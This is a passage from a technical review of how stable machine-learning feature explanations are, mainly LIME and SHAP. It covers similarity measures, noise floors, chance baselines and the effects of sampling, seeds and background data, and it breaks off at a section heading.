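In rank-biased overlap, a smaller p puts more weight on the top of the list. If the sum stops at depth k, identical lists score only 1 − pᵏ, so one should divide the score by that value. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) reports a simulation with 50,000 orderings of 50 features. Rank-biased overlap varied smoothly, while the other measures gave zero similarity for more than half of the orderings.

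| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance (0 if identical) | 0.028 | 0.36 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.2 | 1 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5, rescaled | 0.33 | 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9, rescaled | 0.58 | 1 |

The choice of measure can decide whether a method passes. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, changed a few words in a patient's message and compared LIME's lists of important words before and after. The similarity was 0.75 by rank-biased overlap with p = 0.5, but 0.10 by a measure they call Kendall's tau, which they conclude is too sensitive. Kendall's tau normally counts pairs of features that have swapped order, while their formula counts the positions at which the lists differ. One new word near the top can shift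 every word below it, so their conclusion may not apply to the usual Kendall's tau.

**Structural similarity**, or SSIM, compares two heat maps in small windows. With μ₁ and μ₂ as the average values of the two maps in a window, σ₁² and σ₂² as their variances and σ₁₂ as their covariance, the similarity is

(2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)).

The terms with μ compare brightness, and the terms with σ compare patterns. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero, and the final score is the average over all windows. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, then use windows of 11 by 11 pixels.

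Two windows that are both black have an SSIM of exactly 1, so empty areas raise the average. If two maps each highlight a different tenth of an image and are black elsewhere, about 80% of the windows are black in both, so the maps' SSIM is around 0.8 even though the highlighted regions don't overlap.

### Comparing with the noise floor

Suppose A comes from an explainer whose four attributions vary independently between runs, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. Two runs on the same input will then typically be 0.028 apart, which is also the distance between A and B. A change from A to B would be no evidence that the input mattered, even though the top feature changed. The distance from A to C is almost 13 times the typical distance between runs.

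Patel explained the predictions for 120 people three times each with SHAP and five times each with LIME, and compared every pair of runs. Patel counted a change as large if it exceeded the 95th percentile of these differences. By construction, about 5% of the reruns on unchanged inputs exceed this threshold, so a test in which 5% of the explanations show a large change gives no evidence of anything beyond the variation between reruns.

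It also matters whether the two explanations use the same seed. With the same seed, LIME draws the same random samples for both, and much of the sampling error cancels. Patel used the same seed to compare original and rounded ages, but different seeds for the noise floor. As a result, LIME's rankings agreed better after the ages were rounded (a median Spearman correlation of at least 0.986) than between two runs on unchanged data (0.944). Rounding still changed the rankings slightly, but a person comparing two ordinary runs could not have detected this without the shared seed. A shared seed is therefore better for measuring the effect of the input, while different seeds better capture the variation a user would see.

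Repeated runs can also show how far down a feature ranking the order is reliable. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* runs each explainer 50 times per input and estimates the distribution of each feature's attribution. The separation between two features is 1 minus the ratio of the area their distributions share to the total area they cover together. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features that are all separated from each other by at least a chosen threshold.

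For example, suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the attributions in A are normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the separations are all close to 1, so A is 4-stable. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the separation between the first two features is only 0.55, so A is 1-stable. This guarantees nothing, because a list of one feature contains no pair to separate.

Gradient maps and other explainers without random sampling have a noise floor of practically zero. Almost any change will exceed it, so the comparison with chance matters more for these explainers.

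### Comparing with chance

A similarity of 0.5 can be better or worse than chance, depending on the number of features. If an explainer ranked features at random, the average top-3 overlap between two explanations would be 0.63 with four features but 0.09 with 20. Rescaling can hide the chance level. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar convert the Spearman correlation to a scale from 0 to 1 before averaging it with other measures, so two unrelated maps score 0.5 on that measure.

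The simplest baseline is an explainer that returns random numbers, which should fail any sensible test. Sengupta and colleagues included one when they measured how much explanations of brain recordings drift from one moment to the next. Integrated gradients had a low drift of 0.0236, but the random explainer's was even lower, at 0.0042, so low drift on this test can't be evidence of a good explanation. The random explainer also drifted less than integrated gradients and SHAP on the other two datasets in the comparison.

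A baseline of random numbers can also be too easy to beat. If a bank's model relies mostly on income and debt, the explanations for two unrelated applicants will look alike. A stricter baseline shuffles the pairs, matching each applicant's explanation with that of another applicant chosen at random. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes this kind of shuffling for comparing the internal representations of two models, and it also works for explanations. An explainer passes only if two explanations for the same applicant are more alike than explanations for different applicants.

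*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It compares explanations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Every pair in the real data exceeded 0.5, but so did 51% and 67% of the pairs in two of the null groups. The 0.5 threshold would have looked strict if the only baseline had been the randomised control, where every pair was close to 0.

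### Dividing by the change in the input or the output

Some measures relate the change in the explanation to another change. The local Lipschitz estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, for example, is the largest change in the attribution per unit of change in the input. They say that no single value is ideal and use the estimate only to compare explainers. The estimate is unreliable for a random explainer, because the sampling noise doesn't shrink as the two inputs get closer. If two runs typically differ by 0.028 and the inputs are 0.001 apart, the ratio is 28 even if the change in the input has no effect on the attribution. This may partly explain why LIME and SHAP looked less stable than gradient methods in their experiments.

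Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed, leaves out the division:

max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ over all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r.

Max-sensitivity is never larger than r times the Lipschitz estimate, and it stays finite if the attributions are bounded. For the bank that scores applicants by the larger of two debts, the gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1) where the debts are equal, a change of length 1.41. For an applicant at (1.00, 0.99), the nearest point with equal debts is 0.007 away, so the Lipschitz estimate is about 200. For an applicant at (1.000, 0.999), the estimate is about 2,000. Max-sensitivity is 1.41 in both cases, provided r is large enough to reach the jump.

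Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that these measures ignore what the model is doing. A network can give two similar inputs the same label while representing them very differently inside, and they argue that the explanation should then change too. They propose three ratios, all restricted to nearby inputs with the same label. The numerator is always the relative change in the explanation,

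‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖,

where the division is feature by feature. The denominators are:

| Measure | Denominator |
|---|---|
| Relative input stability | ‖(x − x′) / x‖ |
| Relative representation stability | The same relative change, computed on the network's internal representation |
| Relative output stability | ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, where h is the raw score |

Any denominator smaller than a small constant ε_min is replaced with ε_min. Each measure is the largest ratio found, so despite the names, a higher value means less stability. Dividing by φ(x) makes explainers with different scales comparable, but it also gives great weight to changes in unimportant features. An increase of 0.01 is a 1,000% change for an attribution of 0.001, but only about a 3% change for an attribution of 0.30.

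Discarding pairs whose label changed leaves the distances between explanations in the remaining pairs as they are, whereas dividing by the output change rescales every distance. After division, a large change in the explanation can look harmless because the score also changed a lot.

When the score hardly changes, the ratio becomes large instead. From A to B, the relative change in the explanation is 0.098. If the raw score changes by 0.1, the ratio is 0.98, and if it changes by 0.001, the ratio is 98. If the score doesn't change at all, the ratio depends only on ε_min, and is 98 for an ε_min of 0.001 and about 98,000 for an ε_min of 0.000001. Because the measure keeps the largest ratio, a single pair with an unusually stable score can decide the result.

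Relative output stability is therefore a poor main measure for explanations that change while predictions don't. Reporting the two changes separately, as Patel does, is clearer. For SHAP, the correlation between the change in the age attribution and the change in the score was between 0.42 and 0.76. Larger changes in the attribution tended to come with larger changes in the score, but the score changes left much of the variation in the attribution changes unexplained.

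### Four axioms of reliability

Sengupta and colleagues combine several kinds of stability in their Explanation Reliability Index. For each kind, they compute the average distance Δ between the original explanation and the explanations after small, ordinary changes, and convert it to the score 1/(1 + Δ). With Euclidean distance, a change from A to B scores 0.97, even though the top feature changes. Expressing the same attributions as percentages instead of fractions lowers the score to 0.26. The score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale and the distance measure.

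The index rests on four axioms, which differ from those in Sarpong and Commey's survey. The survey's axioms, such as completeness, are properties that an explainer either has or lacks. Three of the four reliability axioms, all except redundancy, are much weaker than they appear:

- **Small perturbations.** The change in the explanation must be at most a constant times the change in the input. Without a limit on the constant, an explainer can meet this requirement and still be very unstable.
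- **Redundancy.** If two features carry the same information, merging them should not change the explanation. The test deletes one feature's attribution and compares the rest with the explanation of the merged input. If a model adds up two copies of an income figure, Shapley values give each copy half the credit, so deleting one loses half of it. Shapley values therefore fail, although completeness and symmetry (equal credit for features with equal roles) require the equal split.
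- **Smooth evolution.** As the explanation's drift approaches zero, for instance between two nearly identical versions of a model, the score must approach 1. This is a requirement on the scoring formula, and 1/(1 + Δ) meets it whatever the explainer does.
- **Distribution shift.** The average explanation should change little if the population changes little. Individual explanations can still change a great deal if the changes cancel out.

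None of the four axioms deals separately with run-to-run variation. An explainer that gives Alice two different lists for the same application would score poorly on the first axiom's test, but the score alone would not show whether the input or the seed caused the difference.

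## Repeating LIME on the same instance

LIME's explanations of the same prediction can differ between runs. The size of the difference depends on the number of random samples, on settings that many users leave at their defaults, and on how close the features are in importance.

### How LIME builds an explanation

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe what the standard software does with a table of data, such as loan applications. With feature selection included, there are five steps:

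1. LIME divides each feature's range into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. It then creates 5,000 artificial applicants, choosing a random bin for each feature and a random value inside that bin.
2. The model scores every artificial applicant.
3. LIME gives more weight to artificial applicants that share more bins with the real one. If m features fall into a different bin, the weight is exp(−m/(2ν²)), where ν is the kernel width.
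4. LIME selects a fixed number of features, for example five. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with Lasso, a type of regression that sets many coefficients to zero.
5. LIME fits a linear surrogate to the weighted scores, using only the selected features.

The surrogate's coefficients w, which are the explanation, minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w₀ − w·zᵢ′)² + λ‖w‖²,

where zᵢ is an artificial applicant and πᵢ is its weight. The vector zᵢ′ contains a 1 for each feature that falls into the real applicant's bin and a 0 for each feature that does not. The first part is weighted least squares, which makes the surrogate fit best where the weights are largest. The second part, a ridge penalty, pulls the coefficients towards zero. Its default strength is λ = 1, which makes almost no difference with 5,000 samples and weights close to 1.

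Only the first step is random. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that the random values inside the bins add to the variation. The surrogate treats two artificial applicants with incomes of 2,100 and 2,900 euros as identical if both incomes are in the same bin, but the model may give them different scores.

The number of samples, the bins, the kernel width, the selection method and the penalty stay the same from run to run, but they are fairly arbitrary, and changing them changes the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default kernel width as √(0.75d) for d features. At this width, an artificial applicant who differs from the real one in every feature still has a weight of exp(−2/3), or 0.51, so the "local" explanation depends heavily on artificial applicants who are nothing like the real one. Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that a feature's coefficient can vanish at certain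 kernel widths. The bins also have a large effect. According to *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), binning removes the obvious link between LIME's coefficients and the slope of the model.

LIME first segments an image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels. It then hides random sets of superpixels and fits the surrogate to the model's scores for the altered images. The segmentation method is another setting, and it determines what the features are.

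### Why close features change places

Suppose that, with unlimited samples, LIME would give income a coefficient of 0.10 and debt a coefficient of 0.09. In a single run, each coefficient has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between the two coefficients then has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.014, so debt ranks above income in about 24% of runs. Two runs produce different rankings if debt ranks above income in exactly one of them, which has a probability of 2 × 0.24 × 0.76, or about 36%.

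Drawing four times as many samples halves the errors, and two runs then disagree about 14% of the time. With sixteen times as many, that falls to about 0.5%. If the coefficients were 0.10 and 0.099 instead, the gap would be a tenth as large, and LIME would need 100 times as many samples for the same reliability. If they were exactly equal, two runs would disagree half the time, however many samples LIME drew.

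In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 20 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 samples per run. Every run had the same top two features, but only 61% of the pairs of runs had the same feature in first place. This implies that one feature ranked first in 15 runs and the other in 5, almost the same split as in the example.

In another test, Zhou and colleagues ran LIME 100 times and had it select five of the 30 features each time. Only three features appeared in all 100 runs. A near-tie for last place on the list changes the explanation more than a near-tie at the top, because one of the two features is left out entirely.

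Near-ties are also more common in models with many features. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) applied LIME to a credit model with 100 features. Many of the features got low coefficients, and almost all of them looked equally important. They advise reducing the number of features before training the model.

### Repeated runs on different models

In *DLIME*, Zafar and Khan (2019) ran LIME ten times on a randomly chosen patient from each of three medical datasets. They used the Jaccard distance, which is 100% minus the Jaccard overlap, to measure how much the feature lists differed.

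| Dataset | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9% | 58% |
| Liver disease | 18% | 55% |
| Hepatitis | 16% | 39% |

The explanations varied much more for the neural networks than for the random forests, even though both kinds of model were more than 90% accurate on every dataset. The exact percentages may not hold for other patients, because they come from only one patient per dataset.

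Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, separate three sources of uncertainty: the random samples, the settings, and differences in the explanations' credibility across inputs. They ran LIME 100 times on each of two newsgroup documents. For one document, LIME always selected the relevant words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For the other, it selected uninformative words, although the classifier was 92% accurate.

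Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Over 50 runs, LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age, for two high-risk defendants. Zhang and colleagues considered these explanations trustworthy because the features hardly varied between runs or between the two defendants.

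But consistent explanations can still be wrong, as another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows. They created data with six regions, and in each region three of the eight features determined the label. LIME often selected the features that separated the regions instead of those that determined the label within them. For one region, it found the right features only when it drew samples ten times closer to the input. Repeating LIME with the original setting would not have revealed the mistake.

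Visani and colleagues designed two indices for measuring variation between runs, both on a scale from 0 to 100:

- The **variables stability index** (VSI) compares the selected features. For each pair of runs, it divides the number of features that both runs selected by the length of the list, then averages over all pairs.
- The **coefficients stability index** (CSI) compares the coefficients. For each run that selects a feature, it calculates a 95% confidence interval for the feature's coefficient. It then finds the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, and averages this share over the features.

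They tested the indices on a credit model trained on data from several Italian financial institutions, using ten LIME runs and selecting seven of 20 features. Well-chosen settings gave high values on both indices. When the kernel width and ridge penalty were poorly chosen, explanations for the same applicant differed greatly between runs, and the indices detected this instability.

But high values on both indices don't guarantee a stable ranking. In the example with income and debt, a list of two features always contains both, so the VSI is 100. Two intervals for the same coefficient fail to overlap only if the estimates are more than 0.039 apart, which happens in about 0.6% of pairs. The CSI is therefore about 99.4, even though the top feature differs in 36% of the pairs. Drawing fewer samples wouldn't lower the CSI, because the intervals would widen along with the errors. A low CSI mainly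 shows that the coefficients vary more than the regression formula predicts. The VSI also has a high chance level, since selecting seven of 20 features at random gives an average of 35.

Recent studies still disagree about how serious the problem is. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists run-to-run variation and the difficulty of choosing a kernel width among LIME's limitations. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) reports very consistent coefficients over ten runs for a model that detects faults in energy systems. Both findings are plausible because the variation depends heavily on the model and the gaps between its features.

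The variation is therefore worth measuring for each model, which usually doesn't take many runs. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, the stability estimates for LIME changed little with the number of runs, although five runs made the features of one dataset look more clearly separated than they were.

### How segmentation affects the result

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested LIME on a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices, budgets and forms. They compared two common superpixel methods, Quickshift and SLIC, with boxes around the text and with plain grids. For each, they ran LIME repeatedly with new samples and calculated the average Spearman correlation between the runs. They also measured how quickly the network's confidence recovered as they restored regions to a blank page, starting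 with those LIME ranked most important. A high recovery score means that LIME had found regions that mattered to the network.

| Regions | Correlation between runs | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.080 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.374 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.764 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.266 |

The better consistency seems to come from having fewer regions, more than from matching the regions to the structure of the document, which Telnoff and colleagues partly credit. The 4 × 4 grid ignores the text completely and was the most consistent of all. When Telnoff and colleagues combined the text boxes with increasingly fine grids, the correlation fell from 0.843 with a 4 × 4 grid to 0.615 with a 30 × 10 grid.

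The number of superpixels, the regions LIME divides an image into, may also affect how stable its explanations are. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that LIME's coefficients stabilize with enough samples, but the number needed for this guarantee grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so doubling the superpixels multiplies it by at least 128. This is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer samples may be enough in practice.

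Matching the document's structure did help LIME find what the network used. Many documents in this dataset carry an identification code that reveals their type, and networks learn to rely on it. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of the 60 documents that Telnoff and colleagues checked. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15. Someone who chose the segmentation only for its consistency would pick the 4 × 4 grid, whose cells are too large to isolate a short code.

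### More samples or a fixed seed

Drawing more samples is the simplest remedy. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for tabular data, the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows. Those values still depend on the bins and the kernel width, so a stable list may only reflect poorly chosen settings.

The time LIME takes depends on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest's prediction using 5,000 samples, but about ten minutes to explain an image network's prediction. Using sixteen times as many samples, as in the near-tie example, would take more than two and a half hours for that network.

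Fixing the random seed is easy and makes LIME return the same list every time. This helps with record-keeping, because an auditor can reproduce the exact explanation that an applicant received, but it doesn't make the explanation more accurate. If debt ranks above income for 24% of seeds, fixing the seed only decides which of the two orders everyone sees. It also hides the instability from anyone who checks LIME by running it again, and a dishonest lender could try many seeds and keep the one that gives the most convenient list.

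### Changing which samples count

Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME to be "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives distant samples less weight. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found in *GLIME* that, for images, this weighting can cause the instability. In their formula, a sample with m hidden superpixels has a weight of exp(−m/σ²), with a default kernel width of σ = 0.25. For an image with 20 superpixels, a typical sample hides ten and has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a sample that hides one has a weight of only about 10⁻⁷, and only one sample in 50,000 hides fewer than two.

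With such tiny weights, the ridge penalty dominates the fit and pushes all the coefficients towards zero, so small random differences determine their order. In tests on photographs, the overlap between LIME's top 20 superpixels in different runs was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples. LIME was more stable without the weights.

Tan and colleagues therefore draw samples close to the original image and weight them all equally. One version, GLIME-Binomial, converges to the same explanation as LIME but hides superpixels much less often, and it gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. At the default width, however, their formula gives each superpixel only about a one in nine million chance of being hidden. For an image with 40 superpixels, all 400 samples would almost always be copies of the original, so the coefficients would be stable but contain no information about which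 parts of the image matter. Another version, GLIME-Gauss, avoids this by adding random noise to the image, and it needed similarly few samples. However, it measures the effect of slightly altering a region rather than removing it.

A wider kernel also reduces the variation because more samples significantly affect the fit. But the surrogate then covers a larger area, where a straight line usually fits the model less well. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) measured this fit by R², the share of the variation in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces. In a one-feature example, wider kernels raised the CSI and lowered R². OptiLIME lets the user set a target for R², such as 0.9, and searches for the widest kernel that meets it.

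OptiLIME shows the trade-off between fit and stability but can't remove it. When Visani and colleagues explained a mortality-risk model's predictions for two people, one explanation needed a narrower kernel to reach the same R² and was less stable. If the ridge penalty is kept, a very narrow kernel can worsen both fit and stability. In Tan and colleagues' tests, LIME's R² was close to zero at the default kernel width for images. Visani and colleagues recommend leaving out the penalty.

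Zafar and Khan's method, DLIME, does not use random samples. It groups the training data into clusters, finds the cluster nearest to the patient and fits the surrogate to the real patients in that cluster. The Jaccard distance between runs is 0 because nothing in the method is random.

DLIME needs the training data, and it often has few examples to work with. The hepatitis dataset had 80 usable patients with 20 features, and 80% of the patients were used for training. That left 64 patients for two clusters, compared with LIME's 5,000 samples. Zafar and Khan acknowledge that small datasets may make the explanations less accurate. They didn't report how well the surrogates matched the models, so DLIME's perfect stability score is weak evidence that the explanations are good.

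### Testing for ties and showing the uncertainty

S-LIME, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses a statistical test to choose the number of samples. Each time Lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates and estimates the probability that a new run would reverse their order. If this probability is above a set limit, S-LIME calculates how many samples it needs and starts again. For income and debt, a limit of 5% would require about 11 times as many samples, and two runs would then disagree about 2% of the time.

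Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on a network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. For one patient, two runs of LIME agreed on the most important feature only 37% of the time, while S-LIME always selected the same one. However, S-LIME could use up to 100,000 samples, while LIME used 1,000. S-LIME needs an upper limit because it would otherwise never stop sampling when two features are equally important. In the breast cancer example, it reached its limit of 10,000 samples without fully settling which of two almost equally important features ranked fifth.

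Bayesian methods can show such a tie instead of trying to resolve it. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME, which gives each coefficient a 95% credible interval, a range that should contain the true coefficient with 95% probability. Income would have an interval of about 0.08 to 0.12 and debt about 0.07 to 0.11, so a reader could see that their order is uncertain. To test the intervals, Slack and colleagues calculated them from 100 samples and checked whether they contained the coefficients from 10,000 samples. The intervals did so in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the dataset.

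With the same samples and weights, BayesLIME's central estimates are the same as LIME's, so its intervals show the variation but don't reduce it. Slack and colleagues also report that BayesLIME and a similar version of SHAP were on average 53% more stable than LIME and SHAP. That comparison used small changes to the input and more careful sampling, rather than repeated explanations of the same input.

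BayesLIME can also estimate how many more samples it needs for intervals of a chosen width. For images of the handwritten digit 4, the number ranged from 200 to 20,000, so a single default will be larger than necessary for some images and too small for others.

*BayLIME* (2020) uses Bayesian statistics differently, combining the samples with prior knowledge about which features matter, which can come from another explainer. The prior is the same in every run, so giving it more weight makes the explanations more consistent. Without an informative prior, BayLIME behaves much like LIME. Because the extra stability comes from the prior, a wrong prior can make BayLIME repeat the same mistake in every run.

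## Repeating SHAP on the same instance

Exact SHAP values don't change between runs if the model, the instance and the background data stay the same, because the Shapley formula then has only one answer. But most versions of SHAP estimate that answer from a sample of coalitions (subsets of features), and many people also draw new background data for each run. Either source of variation can change the list of top features, and correcting one doesn't correct the other.

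### The formula

To explain the prediction for an applicant x, SHAP gives every coalition S a value. It keeps the applicant's own data for the features in S, fills in the other features from a row of background data, and averages the model's predictions over all K rows:

v(S) = (1/K) Σₖ f(x_S, zₖ),

where x_S is the applicant's data for the features in S and zₖ is the rest of the data, from row k. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

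φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that don't contain i. The fraction in square brackets is the share of all possible orders in which the features in S come first and feature i comes next. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in v when feature i joins, taken over all orders. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for joining an empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each of the other two features alone, and 1/3 for joining both.

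With K background rows and d features, the exact calculation takes K predictions for each of the 2^d coalitions. If K is 100, that is 102,400 predictions for 10 features, 6.6 million for 16 and more than 100 billion for 30.

For a linear model, we can calculate how much the attributions depend on the background. If f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d, the formula reduces to φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − z̄ᵢ), where z̄ᵢ is the background's average for feature i. Across backgrounds of K random rows, that average has a standard deviation of σᵢ/√K, where σᵢ is the feature's standard deviation in the population. If |wᵢ|σᵢ is 0.1, backgrounds of 100 rows give the attribution a standard deviation of about 0.01. The noise was the same size in the LIME example, where income and debt were nearly tied and their order often differed between two runs.

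### Which versions vary between runs

Evaluating every coalition gives the same attributions each time if the background stays the same. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) introduced a much faster way to get exact values for models built from decision trees. The method, now called TreeSHAP, tracks the share of coalitions that reaches each leaf of a tree. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), an earlier paper on the method, gives a running time that grows with TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. For 100 trees with 16 leaves each and a depth of 4, that is about 26,000 steps, regardless of the number of features.

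Kernel SHAP works with any model. It relies on the fact that the Shapley values are also the solution to a regression problem. They are the coefficients β that minimise

Σ_S μ(S) · (v(∅) + Σ_{i∈S} βᵢ − v(S))², with μ(S) = (d − 1) / (C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)),

under the condition that they add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction, v(∅). Here C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. The weights μ are largest for coalitions with almost no features or almost all of them. With 20 features, a coalition of one feature has a weight of 0.05, and a coalition of ten has a weight of about one in a million. Kernel SHAP draws a sample of coalitions with probabilities proportional to μ and solves the regression for that sample, so a different sample gives different coefficients. Permutation SHAP instead adds the features in several random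 orders and averages the changes in v.

Kernel SHAP isn't always random, however. Musco and Witter explain in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) that the SHAP software evaluates all coalitions of a given size if the sample budget allows it. With 10 features and a budget of 1,024, it can evaluate every coalition, so only the background data can still vary.

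| Version | Same background in every run | New background in every run |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | Identical | Varies |
| Kernel SHAP with all coalitions | Identical | Varies |
| Kernel SHAP with sampled coalitions | Varies | Varies |
| Permutation SHAP | Varies | Varies |

### How often the top features change

Hwang and colleagues, who described Alice's case, measured this variation on two credit datasets, a medical one and a census one. They trained five types of model: decision trees, random forests, XGBoost, a simple neural network and FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data. For each person in the test data, they ran SHAP five times on the same model, each time with a new background of 100 rows, and compared all ten pairs of runs. These are the results for FT-Transformer with Kernel SHAP and randomly drawn backgrounds:

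| Dataset | Features | Pairs with a different top feature | Pairs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 5.9% | 30% |
| ACS Income | 8 | not given | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 42.9% | 49% |

On Give Me Some Credit, 67.7% of applicants had at least two different top features across the five runs. On German Credit and Diabetes, most of the changes affected only the lower places in the top three.

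Almost none of this showed up in the Euclidean distances. Hwang and colleagues counted a distance as large if it exceeded the distance expected between two randomised explanations, and the share of pairs with large distances rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. But that threshold was very hard to exceed on Give Me Some Credit, where their formula puts it at about 0.125. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in this dataset fell seriously behind on payments, so most predicted risks are small. Suppose the average prediction is 0.067 and an applicant's is 0.02, so the attributions add up to −0.047. If one run attributed all of this to income and another all of it to age, the two explanations would still be only 0.066 apart.

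The threshold for the top three had the opposite problem, because any change in membership exceeded it. The contrast between 0% and 49% therefore depends partly on the thresholds. The 42.9% is a count of how often the top feature differed, so it doesn't depend on them.

Alice is an extreme case. No two of the five runs on her application gave the same top three features, and no feature ranked in the top three in more than three runs. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

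Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models with new seeds while keeping the explainer's seed fixed. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than a new explainer seed did, but on the two large ones it changed them less.

Hwang and colleagues compared explanations of confident predictions (above 0.9 or below 0.1) with explanations of uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). The explanations of uncertain predictions usually varied more, but on Give Me Some Credit, the confident predictions had less stable rankings for several types of model. This is likely because most confident predictions in that dataset are for people with a very low risk, whose attributions are all tiny and close together. Those people would normally get the loan and might never ask for reasons. But a confident refusal can also have an unstable explanation, as in Alice's case, where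 the model put the risk at 0.94.

The study can't always separate the effect of the background data from that of coalition sampling, because the seed that Hwang and colleagues set didn't control all of the coalition sampling. On the three datasets with ten features or fewer, Kernel SHAP had a large enough budget to evaluate every coalition, so the variation came from the background. Accordingly, the disagreement on Diabetes fell to practically zero when every run used the full training data as the background.

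Kernel SHAP sampled only 1,024 of German Credit's 65,536 coalitions. Even with the full training data as the background, the top three features for the two neural networks differed in about 9% to 13% of pairs of runs, which points to coalition sampling as the cause. The problem gets worse with many more features. In a test on heart-rhythm data with 278 features, Kernel SHAP again used 1,024 coalitions and kept ten features per explanation. Two runs shared about five of the ten, and their top features differed in 34% to 38% of pairs.

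### Why another study found almost no variation

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* reports much more favourable results for SHAP. The study ran SHAP and LIME 50 times on each of 50 test examples from four datasets. It compared them by k-stability, the number of top features whose attributions are clearly separated over repeated runs, and required a separation of at least 0.9. For two normally distributed attributions with the same standard deviation, this means their averages must be at least 2.67 standard deviations apart. Two features at that distance would still swap places in about 3% of runs.

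For a random forest, SHAP was at least as k-stable as LIME for all the examples from the Churn and Diabetes datasets, 96% of those from Mobile and 74% of those from Heart Disease. On Churn and Diabetes, SHAP's attributions were practically identical in all 50 runs. The results for three other types of model were similar.

The two studies probably got different results because Hwang and colleagues drew a new background for each run, while the other study seems to have kept one background throughout. That study reports using the same background for LIME and SHAP, but does not explicitly report keeping it the same over all 50 runs. But SHAP could hardly have produced identical attributions 50 times with a new random background each time.

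The Diabetes data, which both studies used, supports this explanation. Its eight features form only 256 coalitions, so Kernel SHAP can evaluate them all, and if the background is also fixed, its results do not change between runs. The study attributes the near-identical results to the large number of samples, which is consistent with this. The usual versions of the Heart Disease and Mobile datasets have 13 and 20 features, or about 8,000 and a million coalitions, and SHAP's results varied on both.

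The choice of models may also have contributed, since Hwang and colleagues often found the most variation for neural networks, which the other study didn't include. Still, a bank told that SHAP is nearly deterministic should first check whether its own software draws a new background for every explanation.

### How many background rows are enough

The SHAP documentation suggests using 100 random rows as background data. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested different sizes on a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 backgrounds of each size, from 100 to 1,000 rows, and used a version of SHAP for neural networks that doesn't sample coalitions. The variance of the attributions for age, summed over all patients, fell from 153 with 100 rows to 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000, so it was roughly inversely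 proportional to the number of rows.

The rankings improved less. Yuan and colleagues ranked the variables by their total absolute attributions over all patients, which should be steadier than a ranking for one patient. With 1,000 rows, the exact order still changed from one background to another, mostly in the middle of the list. In Hwang and colleagues' study, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows on Give Me Some Credit lowered the share of pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19%. The number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of rows, so each explanation required 16 times as many predictions.

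### Why k-means is repeatable but can mislead

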